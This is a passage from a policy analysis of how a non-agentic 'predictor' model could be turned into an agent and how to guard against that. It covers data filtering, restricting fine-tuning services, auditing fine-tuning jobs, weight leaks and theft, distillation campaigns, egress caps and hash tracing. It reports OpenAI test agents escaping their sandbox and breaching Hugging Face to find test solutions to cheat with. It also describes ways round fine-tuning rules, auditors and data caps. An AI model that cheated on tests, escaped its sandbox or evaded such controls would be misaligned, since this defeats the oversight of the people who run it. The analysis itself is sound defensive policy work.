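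Filtering also requires a way to label the text to be removed. Rathi and Radford's classifier marks tokens by subject, and a reader can usually tell whether a sentence is about medicine. Planning is harder to label because it appears in text on many subjects, including repair manuals, novels, court records and clinical trial reports. A filter that removed all text about people pursuing goals would probably remove most of the data, and a model might still learn to plan from what remained. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, a 2019 language model, learned basic French from short French passages in English documents.

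The damage to neighbouring subjects supports the same conclusion. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, suppressing medicine raised the error on questions about biology, its closest neighbour, nearly four times as much as on general questions. Suppressing planning could similarly damage its closest neighbours, which include most of economics, engineering and history.

Goal-directedness would be a better target if filtering worked on it, because a predictor can do without it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model gets from a small number of documents, and not for propensities such as toxicity or a readiness to comply. They tested models that other researchers had trained on data filtered for toxic content, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. Their explanation is a hypothesis based on few models, but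 if it is right, filtering is unlikely to work for goal-directedness, which is also a propensity.

*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) tested whether deleting harmful actions from training data stops a model from learning the disposition behind them. Models trained on records of agents that behaved harmfully leaked information in 24.9 per cent of test runs. When every harmful action was deleted from the records before training, the rate was 24.6 per cent, compared with 15.5 per cent for records that were harmless from the start. The remaining steps apparently still taught the models some of the harmful disposition. A predictor might likewise learn much of the goal-seeking in its training data even if the actions were deleted, although this experiment concerned harmful aims and a much later stage of training.

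### Blocking every kind of retraining

A defence that blocked all fine-tuning would need no definition of agency. *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such a defence. Early in training, the developer selects 70 per cent of the weights, trains only those and freezes the rest at their random starting values. The finished file contains all the weights, but the developer keeps the list of trained ones secret. Someone who fine-tunes the model without the list also changes the frozen weights, which disrupts what the model has learned.

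The method reduced the gains from fine-tuning but did not prevent them. On a test of judging whether a sentence answers a question, full fine-tuning raised the score of an ordinary model with 1.1 billion weights from 50.6 to 79.4 per cent, and that of a protected model from 50.7 to 63.8 per cent. On a test of judging whether a review is favourable, the protected model gained more than three-quarters as much as the ordinary one. These tests used small models and short language tasks, and none involved agents. Someone converting a model could also train it for longer, and Wang and colleagues' theoretical argument covers only one small training step.

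Such a defence would also stop a hospital from adapting a predictor to its own records, unless the developer shared the list. It would not restrain the developer, who has the list. TAR has a similar gap, because the laboratory keeps the unprotected weights, and a thief inside its network might find them too. Filtering leaves no unprotected model to steal, although the laboratory still has the data it removed.

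*Token Buncher* (2025) points out that most defences assume an attacker who uses supervised fine-tuning, and that RL can easily get past these defences. It proposes a defence against RL, but the defence targets harmful behaviour rather than agency. In principle, a developer could block RL by making all of a model's attempts at a task alike, since identical answers earn identical rewards and leave RL nothing to learn from. This would defeat the purpose of a predictor, because a calibrated model has to spread its probability over everything that might happen.

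No published defence from 2025 or 2026 appears to target agentic fine-tuning. Researchers mostly try to make such training safer rather than prevent it. For example, *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on harmless agent tasks made models better at those tasks but also more willing to carry out harmful instructions. Its aim is to keep the improvement without making models more willing to cause harm.

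### A predictor that never learned to act

The best argument for filtering is that knowing about actions differs from producing them. A developer could keep the manuals, histories and clinical trials but remove text that is itself a sequence of actions, such as command-line sessions, browser recordings, game logs and the output of existing agents. A filter could recognise many of these by their format. As with LawZero's sorted data, RL would have fewer chance successes to reinforce, so conversion would take longer.

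This is plausible, but the delay could be short. Hafner and colleagues' video model learned most of what it needed about the effects of actions from 100 hours of recorded controls. A predictor that could already predict the effect of each command might learn to issue commands just as quickly.

Researchers could settle the question by extending the comparison between models with and without LawZero's labels. They would add one model trained without action sequences and another with active suppression of them, and apply Glarou and Jaggi's measure to agency. After checking that the four models forecast equally well, including the effects of actions, they would fine-tune each on the same recordings of completed computer tasks, apply the same RL, and count the tokens and computation each needs to match the converted ordinary model. As Glarou and Jaggi did, they should let the converter choose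 the best training settings for each model, since a defence that works only against bad settings gives little protection.

The experiment is affordable. Training one model of the size used in *Deep Ignorance* takes about 16,000 GPU-hours by the earlier calculation, or $32,000 at $2 an hour, so training four would cost roughly $130,000 before any fine-tuning. Models of that size make weak agents, and the trend across several sizes would matter more than any single result.

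Fine-tuning would still take little computation compared with the original training unless leaving out action sequences greatly increased the number of tokens needed. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-weight predictor on 100 million tokens took 1/150,000 of the original computation. If leaving out action sequences multiplied the tokens needed by 20, as suppression did for medicine, that share would rise to 1/7,500. The tokens needed would have to increase 15,000-fold for the share to reach a tenth.

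## Restricting and screening fine-tuning services

None of the defences built into weights would long delay someone determined to convert an exempted predictor into an agent, so it matters a lot who may retrain the model and on whose computers. The laboratory that holds the weights can let outsiders query the model, fine-tune it for them on its own servers, license the weights to them, or publish the weights.

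| Access | What the holder can see | What the holder can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Every question and answer | The account, but not the answers a user has saved |
| Fine-tuning on the holder's servers | The training data, the settings, the tuned model and every later query to it | The job, the tuned model and the account |
| Weights under licence | What the licensee reports or an audit finds | The legal right to use the weights, but not the copies |
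| Open weights | Almost nothing after the download | Nothing, in practice |

A model's holder loses most of its control once it gives someone else the model file. Until then it can switch off a tuned model at any time, and companies regularly do so for ordinary commercial reasons. OpenAI will shut down its GPT-4.1 models on 14 January 2027, and every customer's fine-tuned version will stop working at the same time. *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models* is a question posted on Google's developer forum by someone whose service depended on a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro that Google planned to shut down in June 2026. A licensee with a copy of the model on its own disk could keep running it after such a shutdown.

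### What a hosted job reveals

To start a supervised fine-tuning job, according to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a customer uploads a file of at least ten examples, each pairing an input with the desired output, and picks a model. OpenAI trains the model on its own machines and returns a model name, which the customer uses to send queries without ever receiving the weights. Google's service for its Gemini models similarly returns an address that accepts queries. According to Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, which lists the contents of a tuning job, customers can choose a folder for the output files only if they are tuning an open-source model.

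In an RL job, the customer supplies tasks and a grader, which scores each response. The example in OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* trains a model to answer questions about a company's security. Half the reward is for choosing the right label, and half is for an explanation, which another model scores. OpenAI receives the grader with the job, so it can read what the training will reward, which testers might never discover by questioning the finished model.

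Google's service can reveal less about a customer's training. For one of its four kinds of reward, the customer gives Google the address of a program that the customer runs on Cloud Run, Google's service for hosting code. Google sends each response to the program and gets back a score. The program could carry out the response, such as by placing an order, and score the result. Google's record of the job would then contain an address and a list of scores. Google could ask to see the program, but the program might rely on computers outside Google's control.

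Hosted services also make conversion much easier. Google, for example, supplies the chips and the training code, and a reinforcement learning job takes hours to days. The sample job in Google Cloud's *Quickstart* generates 16 responses to each prompt, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero, and trains a small adapter. The customer still needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds at the task.

### Refusing whole kinds of job

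A holder can restrict these services with a structural rule, under which it refuses every job of a certain form. For example, it could refuse jobs in which the reward depends on the outcome of a response or is computed by the customer's own program. Staff can apply such a rule without guessing what the customer intends. The alternative is content screening, in which the holder inspects the data or the tuned model and decides case by case.

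OpenAI's RL service had a structural limit of this kind, though OpenAI may not have meant it as a safeguard. According to *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, a post on the Alignment Forum, the service supported only single-turn interactions, so customers couldn't train a model on tasks that involved interacting with people or an environment, such as a live website. But OpenAI's guide explains how to reward a model for the contents of its tool calls, the structured commands it uses to operate other software. A customer could take recorded situations from a long task and reward the right next command in each. The reward needs only one turn if a forecaster estimates how likely each command is to achieve the goal.

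If a fine-tuning service banned reinforcement learning jobs, customers could still train models on supervised examples of agents at work. The sample data in OpenAI's supervised fine-tuning guide is ten conversations in which someone asks about the weather in a city and the model calls a weather function. Recordings of someone using a command line, put in the same format, would teach a model to operate a computer.

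A customer can also use the reward to select training examples before uploading them. The guide recommends a version of this for training a small model, in which the customer collects a larger model's responses and trains the small model on those that meet chosen criteria. If the criterion is whether a response achieved a goal, this is the filtering that Korbak and colleagues list as an alternative to RL. OpenAI also accepts an already tuned model as the starting point for a new job, so a customer could sample, filter and retrain several times, and every job would count as supervised fine-tuning.

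A stricter rule could let customers supply observations while the holder controls everything else. The holder would add the customer's data to the predictor's dataset and rerun the original training procedure on the larger set, which Bengio and colleagues allow. It would also choose which saved version to release based only on prediction error, whereas OpenAI's RL service keeps the three versions with the highest reward. A hospital could then adapt a predictor to its patients without supplying a reward or an example of an action.

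The remaining difficulty is how customers select their data. A hospital that uploads every patient's record is supplying observations, but a company that uploads only the sales calls that ended in a purchase has already applied a reward. The holder could ask for the complete log and check how often calls succeed. A customer who forged the log might still pass this check, although forging thousands of plausible failures is more work than deleting real ones.

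For a Scientist AI, the holder could also restrict a tuned model's output to probabilities, so that no customer can attach a layer that produces commands. This would slow down someone trying to convert the model into an agent but probably wouldn't stop them, because training could still raise the probability the model gives to whichever action earns a reward, and a short program outside the service could then carry out the action with the highest probability.

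### Screening each job

Current content screening would probably miss a model's conversion into an agent. OpenAI screens the training data automatically, then tests the tuned model in 13 categories, such as hate, self-harm and illicit advice, and blocks it if too many answers fail in any category. None of the categories covers acting towards a goal. Microsoft also screens the training data and then the tuned model, and its sample rejection notice lists hate, self-harm and violence. A model trained to operate a computer without saying anything offensive would probably pass both companies' screening.

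*Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) reports the most detailed test of a better screen. Egler and colleagues gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4 a fine-tuning job's training data, access to the model before and after training, and tools for testing both versions. Claude investigated for about 20 turns and then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10. They ran more than 1,400 audits on eight adversarial fine-tunes and five benign ones. They chose adversarial jobs that would be hard to detect. Each training example looked harmless by itself, and many of the tuned models behaved badly only when a user addressed them in a particular way. All eight adversarial jobs had got past OpenAI's existing defences.

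With every tool available, the auditor caught 56.2 per cent of the adversarial jobs while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the benign ones. Most of this success depended on seeing the training data. At the same false-positive rate, an auditor that could only question the models caught 1.4 per cent, and one that could only run a standard set of harmful requests caught 19.4 per cent. An inspector who obtains a licensee's retrained weights without the training data would be in roughly the same position as these two restricted auditors.

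At these rates, most of the jobs flagged by a large service would be innocent. Suppose customers submit 10,000 jobs, of which 10 are adversarial:

- adversarial jobs caught: 10 × 0.562 ≈ 6
- benign jobs flagged: 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100

Only about one flagged job in 19 is adversarial, and four adversarial jobs get through. If staff need a day to review each flagged job, they spend about 106 working days finding six attackers. An attacker can also try again from a new account. If each attempt has an independent 56.2 per cent chance of detection, the chance that at least one of five attempts gets through is 1 − 0.562⁵, or about 94 per cent.

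The estimate of 100 false alarms is uncertain. The 1 per cent rate comes from a single false alarm in 100 audits of five benign models, so the true rate could be around 5 per cent, which would mean about 500 false alarms. Some of the high scores for benign jobs were partly justified, because one of the benign models occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests.

Egler and colleagues reduced false alarms by running ten audits of each job and having another auditor review the results and investigate further. When the auditors could only inspect the training data and question the models, this method caught 49.4 per cent of adversarial jobs with no false alarms, compared with 5.6 per cent for a single auditor with the same tools. It requires at least ten times as many audits, but that is probably worthwhile for a service with few attackers.

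However, the auditor was looking for harmful fine-tuning rather than agency. Its instructions included checking, for example, whether the tuned model still refuses harmful requests. A predictor converted into a harmless flight-booking agent should get a low score, which would be correct by that standard. None of the five benign models was an agent either, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the auditor would detect conversion.

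The arithmetic would also change, because many customers want agents. If 2,000 of the 10,000 jobs trained agents, an auditor for agency with the same error rates would catch 1,124 of them and raise only 80 false alarms. False alarms would no longer be the main problem, but the auditor would miss 876 agents.

An auditor that checks for agency could at least compare the model before and after training in the same way. It could connect both versions to the same simulated computer, give them the same tasks, and see whether the fine-tuned version completes many more. Fine-tuning that improves a predictor's knowledge of chemistry should raise its forecasting scores much more than its success at operating software. Nobody appears to have published an auditor of this kind.

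### What providers allow in 2026

The main AI companies differ widely in what they let customers train, but none appears to refuse a fine-tuning job because it would make a model more agentic. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* recommends RL for agentic workflows, in which a model makes decisions whose results a program can check.

OpenAI is nevertheless closing its fine-tuning platform. It stopped accepting new organisations on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July it excluded existing ones that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will lose the ability to create jobs on 6 January 2027, leaving OpenAI with the simplest structural rule, which is to refuse every self-service job. Microsoft also lets customers train OpenAI's models. In May 2026 it offered RL on o4-mini to its customers generally and on GPT-5 to a limited group (*Reinforcement fine-tuning*).

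Google lets customers fine-tune newer models with reinforcement learning (RL), using a reward they define. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* lists Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and names agentic workflows as a use. Customers can also fine-tune a Gemini model on examples and then apply RL, which is the usual order for building an agent.

Anthropic has been more restrictive. In 2024 AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic’s Claude 3 Haiku model in Amazon Bedrock* announced supervised fine-tuning of one small Claude model and described Amazon's platform as the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude. Neither company appears to have announced supervised fine-tuning for a newer Claude model. Amazon now supports multi-turn RL on its own Nova models, using rewards that customers write, according to AWS's *Custom reward functions for multi-turn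 reinforcement learning with Amazon Nova Forge* (2026).

Other services train agents more directly. Alibaba Cloud's *RL function development guide* explains how customers can write the reward and the code that runs the agent through a task. Fireworks AI, which trains open models for customers, no longer accepts its older, managed RL jobs and directs customers to an interface that supports tools, simulated computers and multi-turn tasks.

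Refusing to fine-tune an open model achieves little, because the customer can download the weights and train them elsewhere. Restrictions on fine-tuning services can therefore protect an exempted predictor only while its weights stay private. The holder of the weights would also have to be stricter than any of these companies, at some commercial cost.

### Access to a Scientist AI and the cost to researchers

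LawZero favours restricting access to Scientist AI. Fornasiere and colleagues write that access "will need to be restricted and regulated" because people could misuse the system. However, they are optimistic about a safe public interface. It would bar questions about how agents behave and accept queries only in "fact mode", the form used only for known information in the training data. A user could ask whether a compound dissolves in water, but presumably couldn't ask the model to continue somebody's email. Users could submit questions but not training data, so this interface corresponds to the most restricted level of access.

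Restricting fine-tuning services would burden people whose work needs an adapted model. A chemist with 50 unpublished measurements can include them in a question, but one with five million probably needs to train the model further. In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a forum discussion among OpenAI's customers, one developer says that instructions and retrieved documents aren't enough to give a fictional character a consistent personality. Screening can also block harmless-looking jobs. The developer who started *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another thread on the same forum, had one fail although the same data and settings had passed before. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again.

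Safety researchers would lose access that some experiments require. Venhoff and colleagues needed a model's internal activity to study what RL teaches, and O'Brien and colleagues needed weights they could attack for thousands of steps. Researchers can lose hosted access too. Egler and colleagues made all 13 of their test models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so nobody will be able to repeat the experiment there from January 2027.

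A holder could run vetted researchers' fine-tuning jobs on isolated servers and delete the tuned weights afterwards. To let them study conversion, it would have to allow reinforcement learning and training on recordings of agents, which it refuses to everyone else. Otherwise, only the laboratory could measure how easily its predictor becomes an agent, and a laboratory that wants to keep its exemption has a reason to report that conversion is difficult.

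## Recorded leaks, thefts and mass copying of outputs

A holder that refuses every request to fine-tune its predictor still depends on the weights not being leaked or stolen. Model weights have leaked several times since 2023, and in the two best-known cases the leak came through people who were allowed to have them. No leading laboratory has confirmed a theft of the weights of its most capable models, and no outside investigator appears to have established one. Companies do report that outsiders have copied their models' outputs millions of times without breaking into their systems.

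### LLaMA and Miqu

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of base models with up to 65 billion weights, and sent the files to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it could not recover the copies people had already downloaded.

LLaMA is the closest historical parallel to a leaked exempted predictor, because Meta had trained it only to predict text. People started retraining it almost at once. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University fine-tuned the smallest version, with 7 billion weights, on 52,000 instructions and answers written by an OpenAI model. The resulting model, Alpaca, followed instructions and cost less than $600 to make. Meta had intended LLaMA for researchers like these, so Alpaca doesn't show what people did with the leaked copies. But Stanford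 published the method, and anyone with the leaked files could repeat it. Alpaca was a chatbot, and making it operate a computer would have taken further training.

In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu, with 70 billion weights, to Hugging Face, a website where people share models. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was an older Mistral model and that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. He suggested that the uploader credit Mistral but didn't publicly demand the model's removal. The leaked files held a compressed version, which other users soon converted back to an ordinary format, fine-tuned and merged with other models. According to Mensch, Mistral had made the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2.

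An exempted predictor could easily leak in the same way if its holder licensed the weights widely. Suppose 100 hospitals each have a copy and a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent.

### The Fireworks breaches

Public reports clearly point to intruders reaching weights in only one case from 2025 or 2026, that of Fireworks AI, which trains and runs open models for its customers. In early October 2026 intruders used internal Fireworks credentials to get into customer accounts. According to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), Fireworks found that the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. Secrets are the passwords and keys that let one program use another. The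 company didn't explain "incomplete", but if it means models saved partway through training, a thief could continue training them.

The second breach began on 23 October at an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks's research and development machines. The next day, intruders used the provider to reach those machines and run their own program. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that they got datasets and other AI-related data, but does not mention model weights. The business magazine Inc. Russia and Seyfferth (2026), in *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen*, both include weights in their summaries of what Fireworks disclosed. The intruders therefore probably reached some customers' weights, though it is not certain how many or whose.

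These were probably customised versions of open models, since that is Fireworks's business. None of the reports mentions anyone retraining them. Getting a stolen file back doesn't undo the theft, because the thief can keep a copy. Investigators attributed the first breach to a financially motivated criminal group, which might sell a model to a buyer unknown to the victim rather than convert it.

Stolen credentials can also spread damage from one company to another. Inc. Russia reports that an attacker obtained an access key that Cursor, a maker of programming software, had given to Fireworks, and later used other exposed credentials to publish a malicious extension. The holder of a predictive model might lose the weights through a supplier even if its own security is excellent.

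### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which stores models for many developers. There is no evidence that they took any weights. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before anyone had identified the intruder, reports access to some internal datasets and credentials but no sign of tampering with public models. According to a later account quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently related to the test they were taking.

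The agents had little reason to take weights. OpenAI found that they were looking for information to help them cheat on the test, and ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* describes their target as test solutions in Hugging Face's production database. The breach is better evidence of how far an intruder could get. The agents uploaded a malicious dataset that made one of Hugging Face's machines run their code, took control of that machine, collected credentials from it, and used them to enter several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face hasn't reported whether those credentials would have opened customers' private models. Even so, it is risky to keep private weights on a site that automatically processes files from strangers.

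### Thefts that nobody has reported

Hugging Face found no bulk extraction of its database from the machines it examined after the July breach, but Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that this doesn't prove nothing was taken. Logs can be incomplete, and investigators may not examine every machine. The same caution applies to the whole record.

Case reports are also a biased sample. The public learned about LLaMA and Miqu because the people who leaked them posted them online, and about the Fireworks breaches because the company noticed the intruders and notified customers. A spy who quietly copies a predictor and retrains it on a private cluster would not post it, and the laboratory might never notice. Victims who do notice may keep the theft secret, at least where no law requires disclosure. The number of known cases is therefore a minimum, and a regulator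 can't infer from it how likely the next theft is. An estimate of that risk has to start from how well laboratories guard the files and who might want them.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), provides the usual measure of security. It defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop, and describes each attacker by the people, time and money available for a single operation.

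| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for an easy target | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
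| SL5 | One of the most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

Encrypting the weights isn't enough to reach a high security level, because they have to be in a usable form whenever the model runs. Nevo and colleagues describe 38 ways to attack a developer, including bribing staff and tampering with hardware. They recommend, among other things, keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely controlled systems and limiting how many people can access the weights. In 2024 they judged that no developer could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

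No leading laboratory appears to have published an outside audit that places it on this scale. Anthropic's own claims suggest roughly SL3. When it introduced stricter security in May 2025, it said the measures should stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers, but it excluded the most capable states and sophisticated insiders, whom SL3 is meant to cover. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework uses RAND's levels as recommended targets for models with certain dangerous abilities, not as measurements of the company's current security.

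Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* calls AI companies' cybersecurity "lacking, to put it mildly" and says a malicious insider might be able to get a model to send its own weights to a foreign government. This is a journalist's judgement, not the finding of an inspection, but the companies have published little that would refute it.

The appropriate level of security for an exempted predictor depends on what a thief could make from it. If a stolen predictor needs only a few thousand GPU-hours of retraining to become a strong agent, its weights should have about the same protection as the agent's. If an exemption also relaxed security requirements on the grounds that a predictor is harmless, the model that takes the least compute to turn into a powerful agent would also be the easiest to steal.

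### Limits on outgoing data

One of the more promising defences against theft is to limit how much data can leave the data centre. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes (GB). If the limit is 1 GB a day, copying the model over the network takes at least 140 days. Anthropic included early controls of this kind in its 2025 security measures.

The delay gives the defenders time to notice the transfer. If they have a 2 per cent chance of detecting it each day, the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed after 140 days is 0.98^140, or about 6 per cent.

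However, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, warn that a thief can compress the weights before sending them. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 would reduce the file to 35 GB and the transfer to 35 days, which in this example raises the chance of success to about 49 per cent. Compression usually reduces accuracy, but a converter who intends to retrain the model may be able to recover part of the loss. A cap therefore has to be based on the size of the smallest version that would still be worth stealing.

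The cap must also allow legitimate traffic. At about four bytes per token, 1 GB is 250 million tokens of text a day, which may be too little for a popular chatbot. A finished Scientist AI would be easier to protect because its answer is a single number. A million four-byte answers total 4 MB, so a cap of 10 MB a day might be enough, even with some overhead. At that rate, copying out the uncompressed file would take 14,000 days, or 38 years. This is one of the few ways in which a predictor is clearly safer to hold than a chatbot of the same size, though returning written explanations as well would reduce the advantage.

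A network limit does not stop someone from carrying out a disk, or a laboratory from retraining the model where it is. It also works only if every connection passes through it. In July, OpenAI's test environment let its models do little more than install software packages through an internal server. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server and worked their way to a machine with internet access.

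Caps on outbound data also do little to protect small files. The rank-1 adapter that Thinking Machines Lab trained with RL would take up about 6 megabytes, so a thief could copy it out within a day under almost any cap. An adapter is useless without the model it was trained on, but if that model is public, a thief needs to steal only the adapter.

### Copying by query

An AI service works by sending outputs to users, so a cap on outputs tight enough to stop copying would usually stop the service too. The most detailed figures are Anthropic's own counts, published in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

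| Company | Exchanges | Abilities it tried to copy, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically acceptable replies |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use and coordinating tools |

Anthropic attributes the campaigns to these companies with high confidence, based on network addresses, request records and, in some cases, information from other firms. It detected MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

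Claude was already an agent, so the campaigns copied agency rather than creating it from a predictor. They are better evidence about whether a company can control who queries its model. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each over the entire period, so the average account could have stayed within the earlier example's limit of 1,000 queries a day, although the real traffic was surely spread less evenly. With 24,000 accounts under such a limit, a converter could ask all 300,000 questions about online orders in 18 minutes.

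The grading requests most resemble how someone might use a predictor. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude score answers against set criteria to provide the reward in RL. Lin and colleagues estimated that one of their runs would need 25,600 such judgements. If all 150,000 of DeepSeek's exchanges had been judgements, they would have covered almost six runs of that size. A campaign can therefore be useful to a converter even if its total is small compared with the others.

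Registering users is only a partial safeguard. Anthropic says the accounts most often exploited came through programmes for education, security research and startups, and much the same groups would deserve generous access to a scientific predictor. Criminals can also take over a legitimate account. Greig describes findings from Google's security teams on "LLMJacking", in which hackers use a company's access to language models and leave it with the bill. In some incidents the charges passed $100,000 in a day. Answering the 300,000 questions would take only about $30 of computing, which could easily go unnoticed in such a bill.

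OpenAI has made similar accusations but doesn't appear to have published counts like Anthropic's. In February 2026 it told a US House committee that people linked to DeepSeek had bypassed its access restrictions, including through third-party services that hid where requests came from, and had collected outputs for distillation. Three US security agencies said in September that six companies based in China had run large campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

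The accused companies do not appear to have answered the counts in detail. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 partly answers the older suspicion about OpenAI by attributing the OpenAI answers in its training data to ordinary web pages. Fortune (2026) describes a wider disagreement about when normal industry practice becomes misconduct. Anthropic calls distillation common and legitimate when a company uses it on its own models, but objects to the false accounts, the breach of its terms and the loss of safeguards in the copies.

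Anthropic also claims that the rapid progress of these companies depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. Its figures don't establish this, because they measure the number of exchanges and not the resulting improvement. RL alone usually did better than distillation alone in experiments by Javaheri and colleagues, which gives some reason for doubt, although the models were much smaller. Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion, because it sells a competing product and presents the campaigns as an argument for the chip export controls it has long supported. The counts may still be right, but outsiders can't check them without the account records.

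### When the predictor is public

If a developer publishes an exempted predictor, a converter can download the file and start training without stealing anything, so the security levels and data caps no longer matter. If a rule exempted predictors but did not cover publication, each developer would decide whether to publish.

People's treatment of other published models suggests that some would modify a predictor quickly. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", which means altered to stop them refusing requests. Many of these may be copies of one another in different formats. Removing refusals is also easier than training an agent, so the number is better evidence of how many people are willing to modify public weights than of how many could complete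 a conversion.

In the summer of 2026, there was a major dispute over whether governments should allow developers to publish powerful models. *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in early August that the United States was considering a ban on open-weight AI. In July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had signed a letter urging policymakers not to ban open-weight models. The companies acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that open models make advanced AI more accessible, let more people find and repair flaws, and give defenders tools comparable to attackers'. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) discusses this letter alongside another open letter from that summer, which called for control over the pace of AI development.

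Hugging Face's experience in July supports the argument about defenders. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with closed commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the attack records from leaving the company. Hugging Face said it wasn't arguing against safeguards on hosted models. OpenAI later admitted the company to a programme that gives trusted defenders more access. This suggests another remedy, but the access has to be in place before an attack to be of much use.

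Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the letter a few days later. He disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and wrote that the opposite seemed "at least as likely". Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that users can bypass the safeguards on an open-weight model and called them "effectively meaningless". A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse and close accounts, as Anthropic did after finding that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Both sides have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

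For an exempted predictor, the letter's strongest argument is the need for outside scrutiny, but vetted researchers working on isolated servers would provide much of that without everyone getting a copy. The argument that defenders need equal tools is weaker in this case, because they could use a hosted predictor to forecast attacks, while an attacker who wants an agent needs the weights or a very large number of answers. A developer that keeps the weights private while researchers measure how hard conversion is can still publish them later, but publication can't be undone if conversion turns out to be easy.

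## Tracing certified weights and their derivatives

Once a laboratory has licensed, published or lost copies of an exempted predictor, a regulator may come across a model and want to know whether it is the certified predictor or a derivative model, meaning one made by modifying the predictor's weights or by training on its outputs. Ordinary cryptography can show whether two files are identical, but showing that one model was derived from another takes statistics, and the answer is much more reliable when the regulator can examine the weights than when it can only query the model.

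### What a hash identifies

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash, often 64 characters long. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file that gives it too. An inspector who approves a predictor can therefore publish the hash of its weights file. Anyone with a copy can compute its hash, and if the two hashes match, the copy is identical to the approved file.

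If the strings differ, the inspector learns only that something has changed. Adjusting one weight out of 70 billion produces a completely different string, and so does a week of RL. Harmless changes, such as storing each weight in fewer bits, have the same effect. The leaked Miqu files, for example, were compressed, so their hash would not have matched the original's. A hash also can't help find a stolen copy, because computing the hash requires already having the file.

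*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool for this that works with models of any format and size. The tool lists every file in a model's folder with its hash (Red Hat, *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*), and the developer signs the list with a private key. Anyone can then check the signature and recompute the hashes. HiddenLayer, a security company that helps to lead the project, says NVIDIA is adopting the format for its catalogue of models. The signature proves who vouched for the files but not that they are safe, and Google (2025) describes models as "an uninspectable collection of weights".

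If an operator adds an adapter, every hash of the original weights will still match, so the signed list has to cover everything that runs. For Scientist AI, that would include the Predictor, the generator, the guardrail code and any added output layer. The inspector also has to confirm that the machine loads nothing else, by examining the running system as well as the stored files.

### A chain of custody

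A chain of custody is an unbroken record of who held a set of weights, where they held it and what they did to it. For an exempted predictor that a laboratory licenses to a hospital, the record could work as follows:

1. **Registration.** When training ends, the laboratory and the inspector hash every file that will run, and sign the list together with the inspection report.
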